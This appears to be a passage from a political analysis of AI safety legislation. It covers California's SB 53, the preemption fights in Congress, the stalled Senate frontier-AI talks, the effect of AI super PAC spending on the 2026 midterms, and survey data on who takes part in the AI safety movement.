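Republican support seems to have fallen as the bill expanded. LegiScan's *CA SB53* records that the state Senate passed an early version in May 2025 by 37 to 0. Open States lists 30 Democrats and ten Republicans in that chamber, so at least seven Republicans must have voted yes. But that version dealt mainly with whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. In July, its author, the Democratic senator Scott Wiener, added the duty to publish safety plans.

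The Senate approved the final text in September by 29 to 8, with three senators not voting. If all eight opponents were Republicans, at most two Republicans supported the law. The Assembly approved it by 59 to 7, with 14 members not voting. Democrats held 60 of the 80 Assembly seats, so all 59 votes in favor could have come from Democrats. Wiener's office described the bill's passage as "a bipartisan vote" in *What They Are Saying*, but one or two Republican votes would be enough to make that true.

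The harder bargaining took place among Democrats, who controlled every stage of the process. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, a stricter bill by Wiener that would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. Governor Newsom vetoed it and then convened experts to design a framework for frontier models, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025). SB 53, a disclosure law, enacted that group's recommendations.

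New York followed a similar course with the RAISE Act. Alex Bores, who later lost the congressional primary in which the AI networks spent heavily, sponsored the bill in the state Assembly. Governor Kathy Hochul, a Democrat, negotiated changes that brought it closer to California's law before she signed it. Some Republicans had voted for the original bill, but its sponsors did not need their votes and so had no reason to weaken it to win them.

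Democrats also control the legislatures that took up two other bills on advanced AI, Illinois' SB 315 and California's SB 813. As first written, SB 813 would have let private bodies certify that a developer's safety practices were adequate, and would have given certified developers some protection in court.

The most serious attempt to regulate frontier developers in a Republican-run state was in Utah, where Republican state representative Doug Fiefia proposed in 2026 that they publish plans for safety and for protecting children. The White House told Utah's legislators that it opposed the bill, which did not become law. Republican legislators who want to regulate frontier developers therefore have to defy a president of their own party, which Democrats in California and New York did not have to do.

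### How members of both parties stopped preemption

In 2025 Republicans put a moratorium on state AI rules into the budget bill that also cut the clean-energy credits. A budget bill needs only a simple majority in the Senate, so the 53 Republicans could have passed the moratorium without any Democrats, but they were divided. Senator Marsha Blackburn objected that it would undermine state laws on children's safety and privacy. Cruz, its main defender, agreed with her on a compromise that would have halved the moratorium to five years and exempted some state laws, according to Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now*.

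The Senate had already narrowed the moratorium on state AI regulations so that it would apply only to states that wanted a share of $500 million in federal funds for AI infrastructure and broadband, according to The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025).

The deal collapsed during a night of votes on amendments. Blackburn said there were "problems with the language", and Cruz withdrew the compromise. Blackburn then joined the Democrats Maria Cantwell and Ed Markey and the Republican Susan Collins on an amendment to delete the moratorium. It passed by 99 to 1, with Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, casting the only vote against. Cruz also voted for it, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*.

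Senators agreed less than the lopsided count suggests. If all 47 Democrats wanted the moratorium gone, they needed only four Republicans to reach a majority of 51. Once they clearly had those four, other Republicans had little to gain by voting to keep an unpopular provision. The vote is good evidence that at least a handful of Republicans would break with their leaders over state AI laws, but it does not show that all 52 who voted against the moratorium support AI regulation.

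Opponents of the moratorium had different reasons. Cantwell said in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote* that she wanted states to be able to fight robocalls and deepfakes. Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas, celebrated a victory over "big tech". Many Republican state legislators and attorneys general had also objected. Cruz blamed China, Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups", but did not mention these Republicans.

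Republican leaders in the House tried again that autumn to pass preemption, this time through the annual defence bill. Governors and members of both parties objected, and in December the leaders left preemption out. *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026) reports that the defence bill passed with provisions on how the military and intelligence agencies assess and use AI. Opponents succeeded without having to win a vote, by making preemption look like a threat to a bill that the leaders had to pass.

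### An executive order in place of a statute

Trump then acted without Congress, signing an order in December 2025 that told the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and other agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. The order also told Commerce to draft a policy limiting some broadband money for states with such laws, and other agencies to consider withholding discretionary grants. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the administration would leave alone state laws that protect children online.

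The objections again came from both parties. Ron DeSantis said that "an executive order can't block states" and that Florida would keep regulating AI. Newsom accused Trump of trying to enrich himself and his associates. Steve Bannon criticised the administration in a post he later deleted.

DeSantis was right that an executive order cannot repeal a state law, and Hochul signed the RAISE Act later that month. But a state that depends on federal grants may decide that an AI law isn't worth losing the money. The cross-party alliance of senators that had removed the moratorium could not remove the order in the same way. They would have needed a new statute, which Trump could have vetoed.

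### What the Senate negotiators could not settle

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 put Congress under sudden pressure to act. Klobuchar and Cruz were already working on a bill with John Thune, the Republican majority leader. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that people in Congress thought it was the only AI safety bill with a chance of passing before 2027 and expected the senators to introduce it within days.

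The three were well placed to pass a bill. Thune controlled the Senate floor, and Cruz chaired the committee that would consider the bill. Republicans had 53 seats, so they needed seven Democrats to end a filibuster, and Klobuchar could help find them. Frontier developers were also commenting on the draft. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, said he wanted "meaningful action over policy perfection".

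The draft would have given developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care", a legal duty to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. The Commerce Secretary could have asked a company to prove it was taking reasonable steps, and sent government auditors to test its models, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The draft went further than California's and New York's laws, which rely mainly on what companies disclose about themselves.

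Negotiators had not settled how much power the government should have to block a model's release. They were considering letting companies challenge a decision in federal court. People who worry most about catastrophe would generally want officials to be able to stop a release before any hearing, while those who fear government control of the industry would want the hearing first.

They also disagreed about which risks the bill should cover. Cruz said he was working on "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats", which does not obviously include an AI system that escapes its developer's control. Klobuchar described the aim more broadly, as making developers work with government experts to test and verify their models. Sanders and Ro Khanna wanted far more. Khanna's plan included certification of new models, criminal penalties and a new federal agency.

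The draft would also have stopped states from enforcing their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. SB 53 addresses the same kind of danger, so Democrats who supported the federal bill might have had to give up part of a law their party had already won in exchange for one that a hostile administration would enforce. Cantwell, who had led the Democrats against the moratorium, publicly raised concerns about the draft on 9 September. Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, described the dispute as one over how far the legislation should go.

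The short time left before the November elections made agreement harder. The House had one week of work left and the Senate about three, and House Speaker Mike Johnson signalled that the House would not act before the elections. On 14 September Trump said that existing powers were adequate, which suggested that he would not sign a bill. After that, Republican negotiators had less reason to make concessions, because they would be taking a political risk for a bill unlikely to become law.

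*Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported on 29 September that the talks had reached a standstill. Cruz said there was no bipartisan agreement on the bill and his committee could not take it up until the "lame duck", the weeks between the election and the new Congress. "I’m frustrated by that," he added.

### The Hawley–Blumenthal bill and the kill switch

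Two other Senate efforts that month already had written bills, so they did not depend on the talks. Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal asked the leaders of Congress for a vote on their testing bill, arguing in a letter that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough" and citing the recent break-ins by AI agents (Solender, 2026, *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*).

Their bill would require developers to give the Energy Department detailed information about a frontier model before releasing it, and the department would judge how likely various disasters were. *Democrats and Republicans Both Want To Regulate AI* (2026), a hostile article in the libertarian magazine *Reason*, says the department could then nationalise the technology. The word "nationalise" alone would make it hard for many Republicans to vote for the bill.

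Hawley was also the lead sponsor of the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors. By April 2026 that bill had 12 cosponsors, eight Democrats and four Republicans, according to Reason. Its article names only Blumenthal as a cosponsor of the testing bill. Hawley's colleagues were evidently willing to work with him on AI, but many more of them would sign a bill about children than one about catastrophic risk. Reason considered the GUARD Act the most likely of the current AI bills to become law.

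On 16 September John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to pass a much narrower measure by unanimous consent, a procedure that lets the Senate pass a bill at once if nobody objects. His AI Emergency Button Act would have required anyone selling an advanced model in the United States to build in a kill switch, which the company itself would control. He told Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, that a larger AI bill "would be impossible" before the election.

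Rand Paul of Kentucky, another Republican, objected. He asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyses prescriptions, and proposed a bipartisan committee to study superintelligence instead. Kennedy refused because he thought another study would only cause delay, according to Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Paul's objection is little evidence of how the full Senate would have voted, since one senator can block such a request, but it shows that Republicans disagree about AI with one another as well as with Democrats.

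In the House, Ted Lieu partnered with a Republican, Nathaniel Moran of Texas, on his own kill-switch bill, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The two bills differ on who could use the switch. Kennedy's would leave the decision to the company. Lieu's would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents, Crowell & Moring explain.

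### Where federal law stood in December 2026

At the start of December, Congress still had not passed a law on the safety of frontier models. Members of both parties were already discussing the subject for the next Congress, according to Cruz, but they disagreed over who should write a bill. He said that taking AI away from the existing committees "makes no sense", according to Boston 25 News' *Senator proposes select committee on AI*. Lau and colleagues report that some Democrats who were about to chair House committees were also lobbying against a special panel, which would reduce their influence.

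Owen Daniels of Georgetown University suggested to AP that Democrats could try to fit their proposals to a framework that the White House sent Congress in March. In it, the White House asked for laws to protect children, hold down electricity costs, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI. Trump would be more likely to sign a bill on those subjects. But none of the five covers catastrophic risk, so safety advocates would have to persuade both Congress and Trump to add it.

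Tighter limits on selling AI chips to China were closer to becoming law. A scandal over the relationship between Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a woman whom American officials suspected of being a Chinese intelligence asset had increased support for them in both parties. Johnson and the House Democratic leader, Hakeem Jeffries, backed adding chip restrictions to the year-end defence bill. Ball and Buchanan had asked for tighter controls in their op-ed. Export controls might slow Chinese laboratories, but they would not require OpenAI or Anthropic to test their models.

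### Blocking is easier than enacting

In 2025 and 2026, alliances between the parties stopped preemption twice but failed to pass any federal law on frontier safety. Much of the difference comes from procedure. A bill with a 70% chance of getting through each of four stages (committee, the House, the Senate and the president) would have a 24% chance of becoming law, if the chances are independent. Its opponents need to stop it at only one stage, and they can do so by letting time run out.

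Klobuchar and Cruz also had to agree on more than Blackburn and Cantwell did, including which risks to cover, who could stop a release, what courts could review and which state laws would survive. Blackburn and Cantwell could vote for the same amendment without sharing any view of what California should do about frontier models.

These cases are few and not independent. The two preemption fights happened within six months of each other and involved many of the same people. The Senate talks faced an election and a president who opposed new rules, and either might have stopped them even if the negotiators had agreed on everything. The TAKE IT DOWN Act had Trump's support and passed easily, so his attitude may matter more than any general weakness of cross-party alliances.

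The state laws partly support the one-party strategy. California Democrats passed SB 53 with few Republican votes, perhaps none in the Assembly, and needed none in either chamber. This is good evidence that one party can enact disclosure rules where it controls the whole state government. It is weaker evidence that a party would enact halt powers, since California's Democratic governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Some Republicans voted for New York's law, which suggests that Democrats can pass such a law without turning every Republican against it.

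California and New York may have acted first for reasons other than party. Many of the largest AI developers are based in California, and both states have big economies that companies cannot easily leave. A large Republican state with the same industry might have felt more pressure to regulate frontier developers than a small Democratic state would.

State laws also depend on Republicans in Washington. Had the moratorium passed in July 2025, California might have been unable to enforce SB 53, which Newsom signed three months later. Advocates who work through state Democrats have therefore benefited from Republicans such as Blackburn and Collins. A campaign to defeat every Republican in Congress could deprive the movement of such allies, though the movement will need fewer of them once there are 56 Democratic senators in January.

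### Britain's parliamentary campaign

British governments face far fewer obstacles to passing laws than American ones. Labour won a large majority in the House of Commons in 2024, and ministers control most of its timetable, so the government could pass a frontier AI bill without another party's help. Labour's election manifesto promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models.

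ControlAI, a London campaign group, tried to hold politicians to something like that promise by briefing them individually and asking them to sign a public statement. By December 2025, more than 100 parliamentarians from several parties had backed its call for binding regulation of the most powerful AI systems. The government has still not introduced a frontier AI bill.

A backbencher risks very little by signing, and many of the signatories sit in the House of Lords, which can delay a government's bills but cannot make it introduce one. Support from Conservatives and Liberal Democrats could make a bill less controversial and reassure ministers that a later government would keep it. But the campaign has to persuade the prime minister and a few of his colleagues. An American campaign that recruited a similar share of Congress would have gained more, because American legislators can introduce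 bills themselves and party leaders often need their votes.

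## Whether AI is already dividing the parties

The AI safety movement can recruit allies in both parties only while both contain politicians willing to join. Partisan sorting, in which opinions on an issue come to line up with party membership, makes such politicians rarer. Republican politicians turned away from environmental protection before their voters did, so a poll showing that both parties' voters worry equally about AI is weak evidence that their representatives will keep cooperating. Voters can also worry about AI without supporting a particular remedy.

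### State legislators before ChatGPT

Several states passed early AI laws with votes from both parties. In *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026) asked why that happened and what might end it. They surveyed state legislators and studied the debates over laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois.

The survey went by email to 7,355 state legislators in December 2021, and 129 offices in 44 states answered, a response rate of about 2%. Those who answered may be unusually interested in AI. Republicans made up 65% of the sample but 54% of all state legislators, and nobody replied from California or Texas.

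The two parties largely agreed about the problem but disagreed about what to do. Sixty-five per cent of the legislators wanted to start regulating AI at once, and 73% called its social and ethical risks a major concern. Among Democrats, 67% preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. Most other Republicans wanted looser government oversight, and 8% wanted the industry to regulate itself. Republicans were also about 31 percentage points less supportive of building the government's own capacity and expertise in AI.

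The sample contained only about 43 Democrats and 84 Republicans, so a gap between the parties has to reach roughly 18 points before chance becomes an unlikely explanation. The survey is therefore decent evidence of a divide over formal regulation, but a real gap of ten points could still exist where it found no significant difference.

How much the parties disagreed also depended on what the AI was for. Among Democrats, 51% thought the risks of police use outweighed the benefits, compared with 18% of Republicans. The gap on autonomous weapons was slightly wider, at 65% to 29%. The parties gave almost the same answers on self-driving vehicles and social media recommendations.

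### Four ways an AI bill becomes partisan

Jacobson and her co-authors describe four "partisan triggers" that can turn a new issue into a party fight: how people define the problem, which policy tool they propose, who speaks for and against it, and which established policy field the issue falls into.

In Illinois, some Republicans opposed an AI hiring measure after legislators changed both the problem they were addressing and the policy tool. In 2019, both parties supported a bill requiring employers to notify job applicants and get their consent before using AI to review video interviews. Two years later, an amendment required employers to report applicants' race and ethnicity to the state if they relied on AI alone to decide whom to interview in person. The amendment contained no means of enforcement, but a small group of Republicans in each chamber voted against it. Because it shifted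 the focus from privacy to racial bias and the requirement from notification to reporting, it is unclear which change lost the Republican votes.

In Colorado, who testified on AI bills seems to have affected how some Republicans voted. A 2021 bill required insurers to test their own pricing systems for discrimination. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce opposed it or asked for major changes, while twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups supported it. It passed on a party-line vote. A 2022 bill was in some ways stricter, because it temporarily stopped police and public schools from buying facial recognition. Six academics testified in favour, and only two witnesses opposed it, one of them from Clearview AI, which sells the technology. Some of the Republicans who had opposed the insurance bill voted for this one.

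The fourth trigger concerns the policy subsystem, political scientists' term for the officials, interest groups and familiar arguments that surround a field such as insurance or criminal justice. A new subject like AI has no settled place among these fields, so sponsors can attach an AI bill to whichever field offers the least resistance. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping".

Their clearest example is a 2019 Idaho law on pretrial risk assessment software, which helps courts decide whether to release a defendant before trial. The Republican sponsor, Representative Chaney, at first wanted proof that the software was free of bias. Supporters warned a House committee about racial bias, which drew the bill into an old argument about race and criminal justice. One legislator denied that such bias existed. A spokesman for defence lawyers called the bill "a solution in search of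 a problem" and said the real injustice was the existing bail system.

The bill narrowly got out of committee. Chaney then dropped the requirement to prove fairness and asked only that the public be able to inspect how the software worked, with no exception for trade secrets. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union had described a lawsuit over algorithms used in Idaho's Medicaid decisions, which interested legislators who had opposed the bill. The debate shifted from who should be in jail to how government uses AI, and the Republican-dominated legislature passed the bill unanimously.

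Chaney also had help from the American Bail Coalition, a trade group for bail insurers, which played a central part in drafting the bill. Its members lose business when courts release defendants without bail, so they had their own reason to want the software restricted. Businesses threatened by AI could similarly bring Republican votes to a bill on frontier models. But the Idaho coalition won unanimous support by giving up the requirement that would have constrained the software most.

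Ball and Buchanan made a similar choice when they presented audits as a matter of national security. This may be risky, because legislators in the survey disagreed sharply about military AI. If a debate about testing models turned into one about autonomous weapons, the parties might divide again.

The researchers suspect that some of the early agreement was a "pseudo-consensus". Republicans may have accepted light rules because they cost business little and implied approval of the technology, while Democrats may have accepted them as a first step or as the most they could get. If that is right, a near-unanimous vote for incident reports would not predict a similar vote for halt orders.

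The evidence has two large gaps. The case studies cover four of the five AI regulations that states enacted between 2019 and 2022, so they leave out any bills that party conflict killed. The data also end before most people had used ChatGPT and before AI money reached elections, and none of the four laws dealt with frontier models. The researchers think the opportunity for cooperation has narrowed since then, citing better-organised lobbying by developers and opinion research from 2025 that found growing partisan divides over AI governance.

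### Equal worry, unequal support for rules

Ordinary Republican and Democratic voters were still similarly worried about AI in late 2025. The Pew Research Center found that nearly identical shares of Republicans and Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life (Gold, 2025, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*). In a Gallup poll that September, 80% of adults wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if this slowed development.

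The next table shows questions about worry alongside questions about remedies. The Future of Life Institute's poll compared Harris voters with Trump voters rather than Democrats with Republicans.

| Question | Who answered | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's social and ethical risks are a major concern | State legislators, 2021–22 | 76% | 70% | 6 |
| Would support privacy legislation | State legislators, 2021–22 | 70% | 61% | 9 |
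| Prefer formal government regulation | State legislators, 2021–22 | 67% | 38% | 29 |
| Prefer an approach to AI that keeps humans in charge | Likely voters, 2026 | 89% | 73% | 16 |
| Government has done too little about AI | Public, in figures that Guardrails Alliance cites | 77% | 53% | 24 |

The surveys differ in date, wording and population, and two of them come from groups that campaign for regulation. Even so, the parties seem to disagree more about what government should do than about whether AI is a problem. Part of the gap over whether the government has done too little may reflect loyalty to Trump, because a Republican who says it has is criticising his administration. A bare majority of Republicans still said the government had done too little. None of the questions in the table covered whether officials should review or block a model before its release, so the results don't show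 how Republican voters would react to the strictest bills.

Data centres divide voters even less. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports that 76% of voters in NBC's November 2026 exit poll said they would oppose a new one in their community. Most Republicans were opposed, although they still voted mainly for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). In the states for which CBS published results, majorities in rural areas also opposed new data centres. Rural areas and small towns favoured Republicans by 16 points nationally, according to KIOS's *See how Latinos, young voters and other demographic groups fueled Democrats' big wins* (2026).

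Many voters could therefore oppose a data centre without changing how they voted for Congress. This supports the single-issue camp's claim that the public has not yet divided along party lines on AI, but it is less encouraging for anyone who expects anger about data centres to move Republican voters to the Democrats.

Local ballots let people vote on data centres without choosing a party. NDTV Profit counts 43 cities that voted to restrict them, while Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 ballot measures. The counts differ, but both are lopsided. They show that organisers can win local majorities against the industry. They are poor evidence of support for testing frontier models, since people may oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity bills and have no opinion about superintelligence.

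### Whether Democrats now own the issue

In November 2025 Weigel found that worry about AI was widespread but not tied to either party. Democrats who campaigned on limits to AI won their races that month, and he thought the subject suited them because they were used to attacking large companies and billionaires. Miller and colleagues describe how, a year later, Democrats in Texas, Ohio, Wisconsin and Pennsylvania targeted data centres or the technology industry. Greg Casar called the result an "early tremor of a much bigger AI earthquake".

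Some Republicans responded by moving closer to voters' views. Greg Abbott, the governor of Texas, had wanted his state to be the "epicenter of AI development", but in 2026 he announced a halt to new permits for data centres. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, dismissed the change as "in name only", and Abbott lost. Ken Paxton, the state's Republican candidate for the Senate, also changed his position and lost.

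This is the opposite of what happened on the environment. But if candidates change their minds and still lose, their colleagues may conclude that changing position is pointless. Florida offers a more encouraging example for Republicans who want stricter rules. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on advertisements for Byron Donalds. He then backed state AI regulations that the group's funders opposed, and won the governorship.

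Democrats are not united either. Jimmy Panetta, a California congressman whom Leading the Future helped with nearly $600,000, stressed the importance of "preserving American innovation and competitiveness". Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat, was among the network's main beneficiaries but called for federal guardrails.

There is little evidence on which party voters trust with AI, beyond Rob Flaherty's claim that Democrats now lead. CBS News (2026) found that just over half of voters had an unfavourable view of the Democratic Party, even on the night it won both chambers. Voters could prefer Democrats on AI for now because they are angry with Trump, and change their minds once Democrats have to govern.

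### How the candidates with AI money did

Both large AI networks backed winning candidates. Public First, which runs separate committees for each party, backed 17 candidates for Congress, and ten won. Two of them had written state AI bills: Scott Wiener, the author of California's SB 53, and Manny Rutinel of Colorado. Leading the Future backed 48 candidates. When NDTV Profit published its tally, 41 had won and two races were undecided.

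The Democrats Public First supported did better than the Republicans it supported. UA.News' *Two AI-linked committees spent $4.8 million backing Graham, who lost*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, says that several Republicans the network supported lost. One was Rhett Marques in Alabama, whom Public First had helped with $960,000 in his primary. Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, one of the two Republicans in its first advertisements, kept his Senate seat.

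The groups that try to punish the industry's allies also did well. Guardrails Alliance spent against Jimmy Gomez, Aaron Flint and North Carolina Republican Laurie Buckhout, and all three lost. Both senators Tomorrow Together campaigned against, Jon Husted and Roger Marshall, also lost.

The table lists eight contests between a Democrat and a Republican in which AI groups took sides, some of them only in the primary.

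| Race | What AI groups did | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Alabama, 2nd District | Public First backed the Republican, Rhett Marques | Shomari Figures, Democrat |
| Colorado, 8th District | Public First opposed the Republican, Gabe Evans | Manny Rutinel, Democrat |
| Florida, 25th District | Leading the Future backed the Democrat; Public First backed the Republican, Scott Singer | Jared Moskowitz, Democrat |
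| Kansas, Senate | Tomorrow Together opposed the Republican, Roger Marshall | Adam Hamilton, Democrat |
| Montana, 1st District | Leading the Future backed the Republican, Aaron Flint; Guardrails Alliance opposed him | Flint's Democratic opponent |
| North Carolina, 1st District | Leading the Future backed the Republican, Laurie Buckhout; Guardrails Alliance opposed her | Don Davis, Democrat |
| Ohio, Senate | Tomorrow Together opposed the Republican, Jon Husted | Sherrod Brown, Democrat |
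| South Carolina, Senate | Committees linked to Leading the Future backed the Republican, Darline Graham | Annie Andrews, Democrat |

The Democrat won all eight races. Candidates on the side of stricter AI rules did well in six, but Republicans backed by Public First lost in Alabama and Florida. Party predicted the winner better than either network's support did. These eight races are not a random sample, but Stan cites a wider Fortune tally of the closest races, in which most Republicans backed by either side lost.

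Gomez is the most interesting of the defeated targets because the national swing between the parties cannot explain his loss to a fellow Democrat, Angela Gonzalez-Torres. Guardrails Alliance spent $300,000 supporting her. But many things besides AI can decide a single race, including how voters judge the two candidates.

The election also removed a Republican who had helped the movement. Susan Collins, who sponsored the amendment against the moratorium on state AI rules, lost her Maine seat to the Democrat Troy Jackson, according to *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026).

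### Why the results do not settle the argument

Democrats would probably have defeated many Republican incumbents in 2026 even if nobody had mentioned AI. Voters had many reasons to reject Republicans. CBS News found that most thought Trump's tariffs had hurt the economy, his immigration policy had gone too far, and military action against Iran had been a mistake. The swing was also broad. KIOS reports that, compared with 2024, Democrats gained 21 points among Latinos, 16 points in rural areas and small towns, and 16 points among men.

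Supporters of the one-party strategy can point to NBC's exit poll, in which 23% of voters called the subject crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a major factor. But people who had already decided to vote Democratic may have agreed that it mattered when a pollster named it. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR NEWS, 2026) reports that in polls before the election, voters did not rank AI high among the issues that would decide their votes. It is also unclear how much the exit poll answers concern AI itself, because Nazzaro and Frazin say the question was about data centres, while the Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* says it covered both AI and data centres.

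The networks' win rates are even less informative, because a group can raise its rate by backing candidates who are going to win anyway. Fairshake, the cryptocurrency network that Leading the Future modelled itself on, claimed a success rate of about 92%. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) found that Fairshake's side won all 74 races where its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Leading the Future also put most of its general-election money into safe seats. Its 85% success rate and Public First's 59% therefore partly reflect which races each network chose, and neither figure measures how many votes the money changed.

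The two AI networks spent most of their money, $50.7 million, on the primaries, and only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races by late October, according to an Intercept analysis relayed by HR NEWS. By midyear, all but one of the candidates in Public First Action's first 11 races had won their primaries, according to an article on Rep. Lieu's office website. The exception was Alex Bores in New York.

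Bores's defeat is weak evidence that voters rejected AI safety. He lost 39% to 35% to Micah Lasher, who also campaigned on the subject. Transformer's *What Alex Bores’ defeat tells us about AI politics* calls Bores an underdog from the start. Lasher had the support of the retiring congressman and the governor, and at least $10 million from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores, but some observers thought its attacks had only made him better known. The race was also a Democratic primary, so it provides no evidence about Republican voters.

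Even the basic spending totals are uncertain, so any estimate of votes gained per dollar depends on which total is used. Public First says it put more than $63 million into the midterms, and NDTV Profit gives at least $54 million for Leading the Future, for a combined total of at least $117 million. White's tracker counted $79 million from AI super PACs across 68 House and Senate seats. The larger total may include advertising that the tracker did not assign to a particular seat. Reports of the industry's spending on Darline Graham range from $4.1 million to $4.8 million. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) says that Anthropic supplied half of the $80 million that Public First Action raised, which would be twice the gift it disclosed early in the year.

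Politicians may draw a lesson from the election even if the evidence doesn't justify it, as they did over prohibition in 1932. Alex Jacquez, a former adviser to Biden, expects members of Congress to fear voters' anger about AI more than the industry's money. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. If politicians believe Republicans lost because of AI, some Republicans who kept their seats could become more willing to negotiate, but Democrats could equally decide to keep the issue for themselves until 2028.

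Leading the Future's spokesman, Jesse Hunt, advised the movement after the vote that regulation needs 60 votes in the Senate and therefore "a broad coalition for action". He is right about the number of votes, but his network also benefits if its opponents spend the next two years seeking agreement from senators it has helped.

### What a fair test would compare

A fair test of the punishing groups would compare Republicans in similar districts who did and did not face advertisements about AI. Suppose those who faced the advertisements lost an average of nine points of vote share since 2024, and those who did not lost seven. The national swing would account for about seven points, and the advertisements for at most about two.

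Even that estimate could mislead, because groups choose targets who already look weak. They could avoid the problem by listing 20 suitable districts and campaigning in ten chosen at random. Few donors would accept this in a close election, but a group could still randomise which towns or households within a district received its material.

Public First would benefit from comparing the Republicans it supported with similar Republicans it did not. If both groups lost at about the same rate, the defeats would be no reason to stop recruiting Republicans. To learn whether its support changed any candidate's position, the network would also need a record of what each candidate said about AI before receiving its money.

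To test for partisan sorting, pollsters would have to ask the same people the same questions over several years. If Republican support for audits fell after Democrats took up the subject, while Democratic support held steady, the single-issue camp's fear would be coming true. If support rose or fell in both parties together, the cause would more likely be something that affected everyone, such as an accident or a new model. The questions would have to name particular measures, because voters can still call AI dangerous after turning against every proposal to restrain it.

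A vote on a frontier AI bill in either chamber of Congress in 2027 would provide some evidence sooner. Public First supported Ricketts, and Leading the Future supported Moskowitz. If Ricketts votes against audits, Moskowitz votes for them, and other members follow the same pattern, party will have mattered more than either network's money.

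## Who is missing from AI safety, and how advocates have approached them

Republican and Democratic voters worry about AI to a similar degree, but very few conservatives work in the AI safety movement. Surveys of people in and around the movement also find few religious believers, people without a university education, or people from poorer countries. Advocates who want to recruit from any of these groups usually have to start as outsiders to them.

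### Who takes part now

The movement has no membership list, so the best evidence comes from surveys of two groups that supply many of its staff and donors: effective altruists, and alignment researchers, who study how to make AI systems reliably do what people intend. The largest surveys are of effective altruists. Sleegers and Moss's *EA Survey 2022* had 3,567 respondents, and the 2024 edition had 2,078. *Key takeaways from our EA and alignment research surveys*, by AE Studio, a software company that also does alignment research, reports on two smaller surveys from early 2024.

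| Survey | Respondents | Men for each woman | Left of centre | Right of centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective altruists, 2022 | 3,567 | 2.3 | 77% | 3% |
| Effective altruists, 2024 | 2,078 | 2.6 | 70% | 4.5% |
| Effective altruists, AE Studio, 2024 | About 250 | 2 | 80% | 2 people |
| Alignment researchers, AE Studio, 2024 | About 125 | 9 | 55% | 4 people |

AE Studio asked respondents whether they were progressive or conservative. Six were conservative, less than 2% of the two samples combined, while more than a third of American adults call themselves conservative. The comparison is rough because many respondents live outside the United States, where the labels mean different things.

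About 80% of effective altruists in the 2022 survey were atheist, agnostic or non-religious, while roughly 30% of American adults have no religion. In Rethink Charity's 2019 survey, more than 90% of 2,513 respondents had or were working towards a post-secondary degree. Three-quarters of those who answered in 2024 were white, and 10% were Asian.

The movement is also concentrated in a few rich countries. Elsey and Moss found in *EA Survey 2024* that 34% of respondents lived in the United States, 13.5% in Britain and 32% elsewhere in Europe. Only about 7% lived in low- and middle-income countries, and about half of those were in Brazil, India, China and the Philippines.

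All these people volunteered to answer, and AE Studio found nearly all of its respondents by posting on two online forums that effective altruists and alignment researchers read. It gave $40 to charity for each eligible response. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) lists the amounts given for the researchers' responses, which add up to 93 donations. AI Safety Camp, a training programme whose funding was in doubt, received 37 of them. One respondent said they had answered largely to help the camp and were not sure they counted as an alignment researcher. The sample may therefore include too many newcomers.

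The surveys also miss most of the people who entered AI politics in 2025 and 2026. A Trump loyalist who signed the Humans First letter, or a parent who came to the Washington assembly, probably never saw an invitation to take them. The figures cover the movement's older, more professional core, which still does much of the research and fundraising.

Conservatives may be missing because few ever hear of effective altruism or because those who join don't stay. Moss mentioned that about twice as many Democrats as Republicans had encountered it. Conservatives may also leave sooner. Of the 79 people on the right or centre-right in the 2022 survey whose answers the organisers could track, about 85% did not reappear in 2024, compared with 75% of those on the left or centre-left. However, the sample is small, and some of them may have skipped the 2024 survey without leaving. One commenter on *EA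 Survey 2022* suggested that a lopsided group can stay lopsided without any discrimination, because people prefer to be around others like themselves.

### Republicans in Washington

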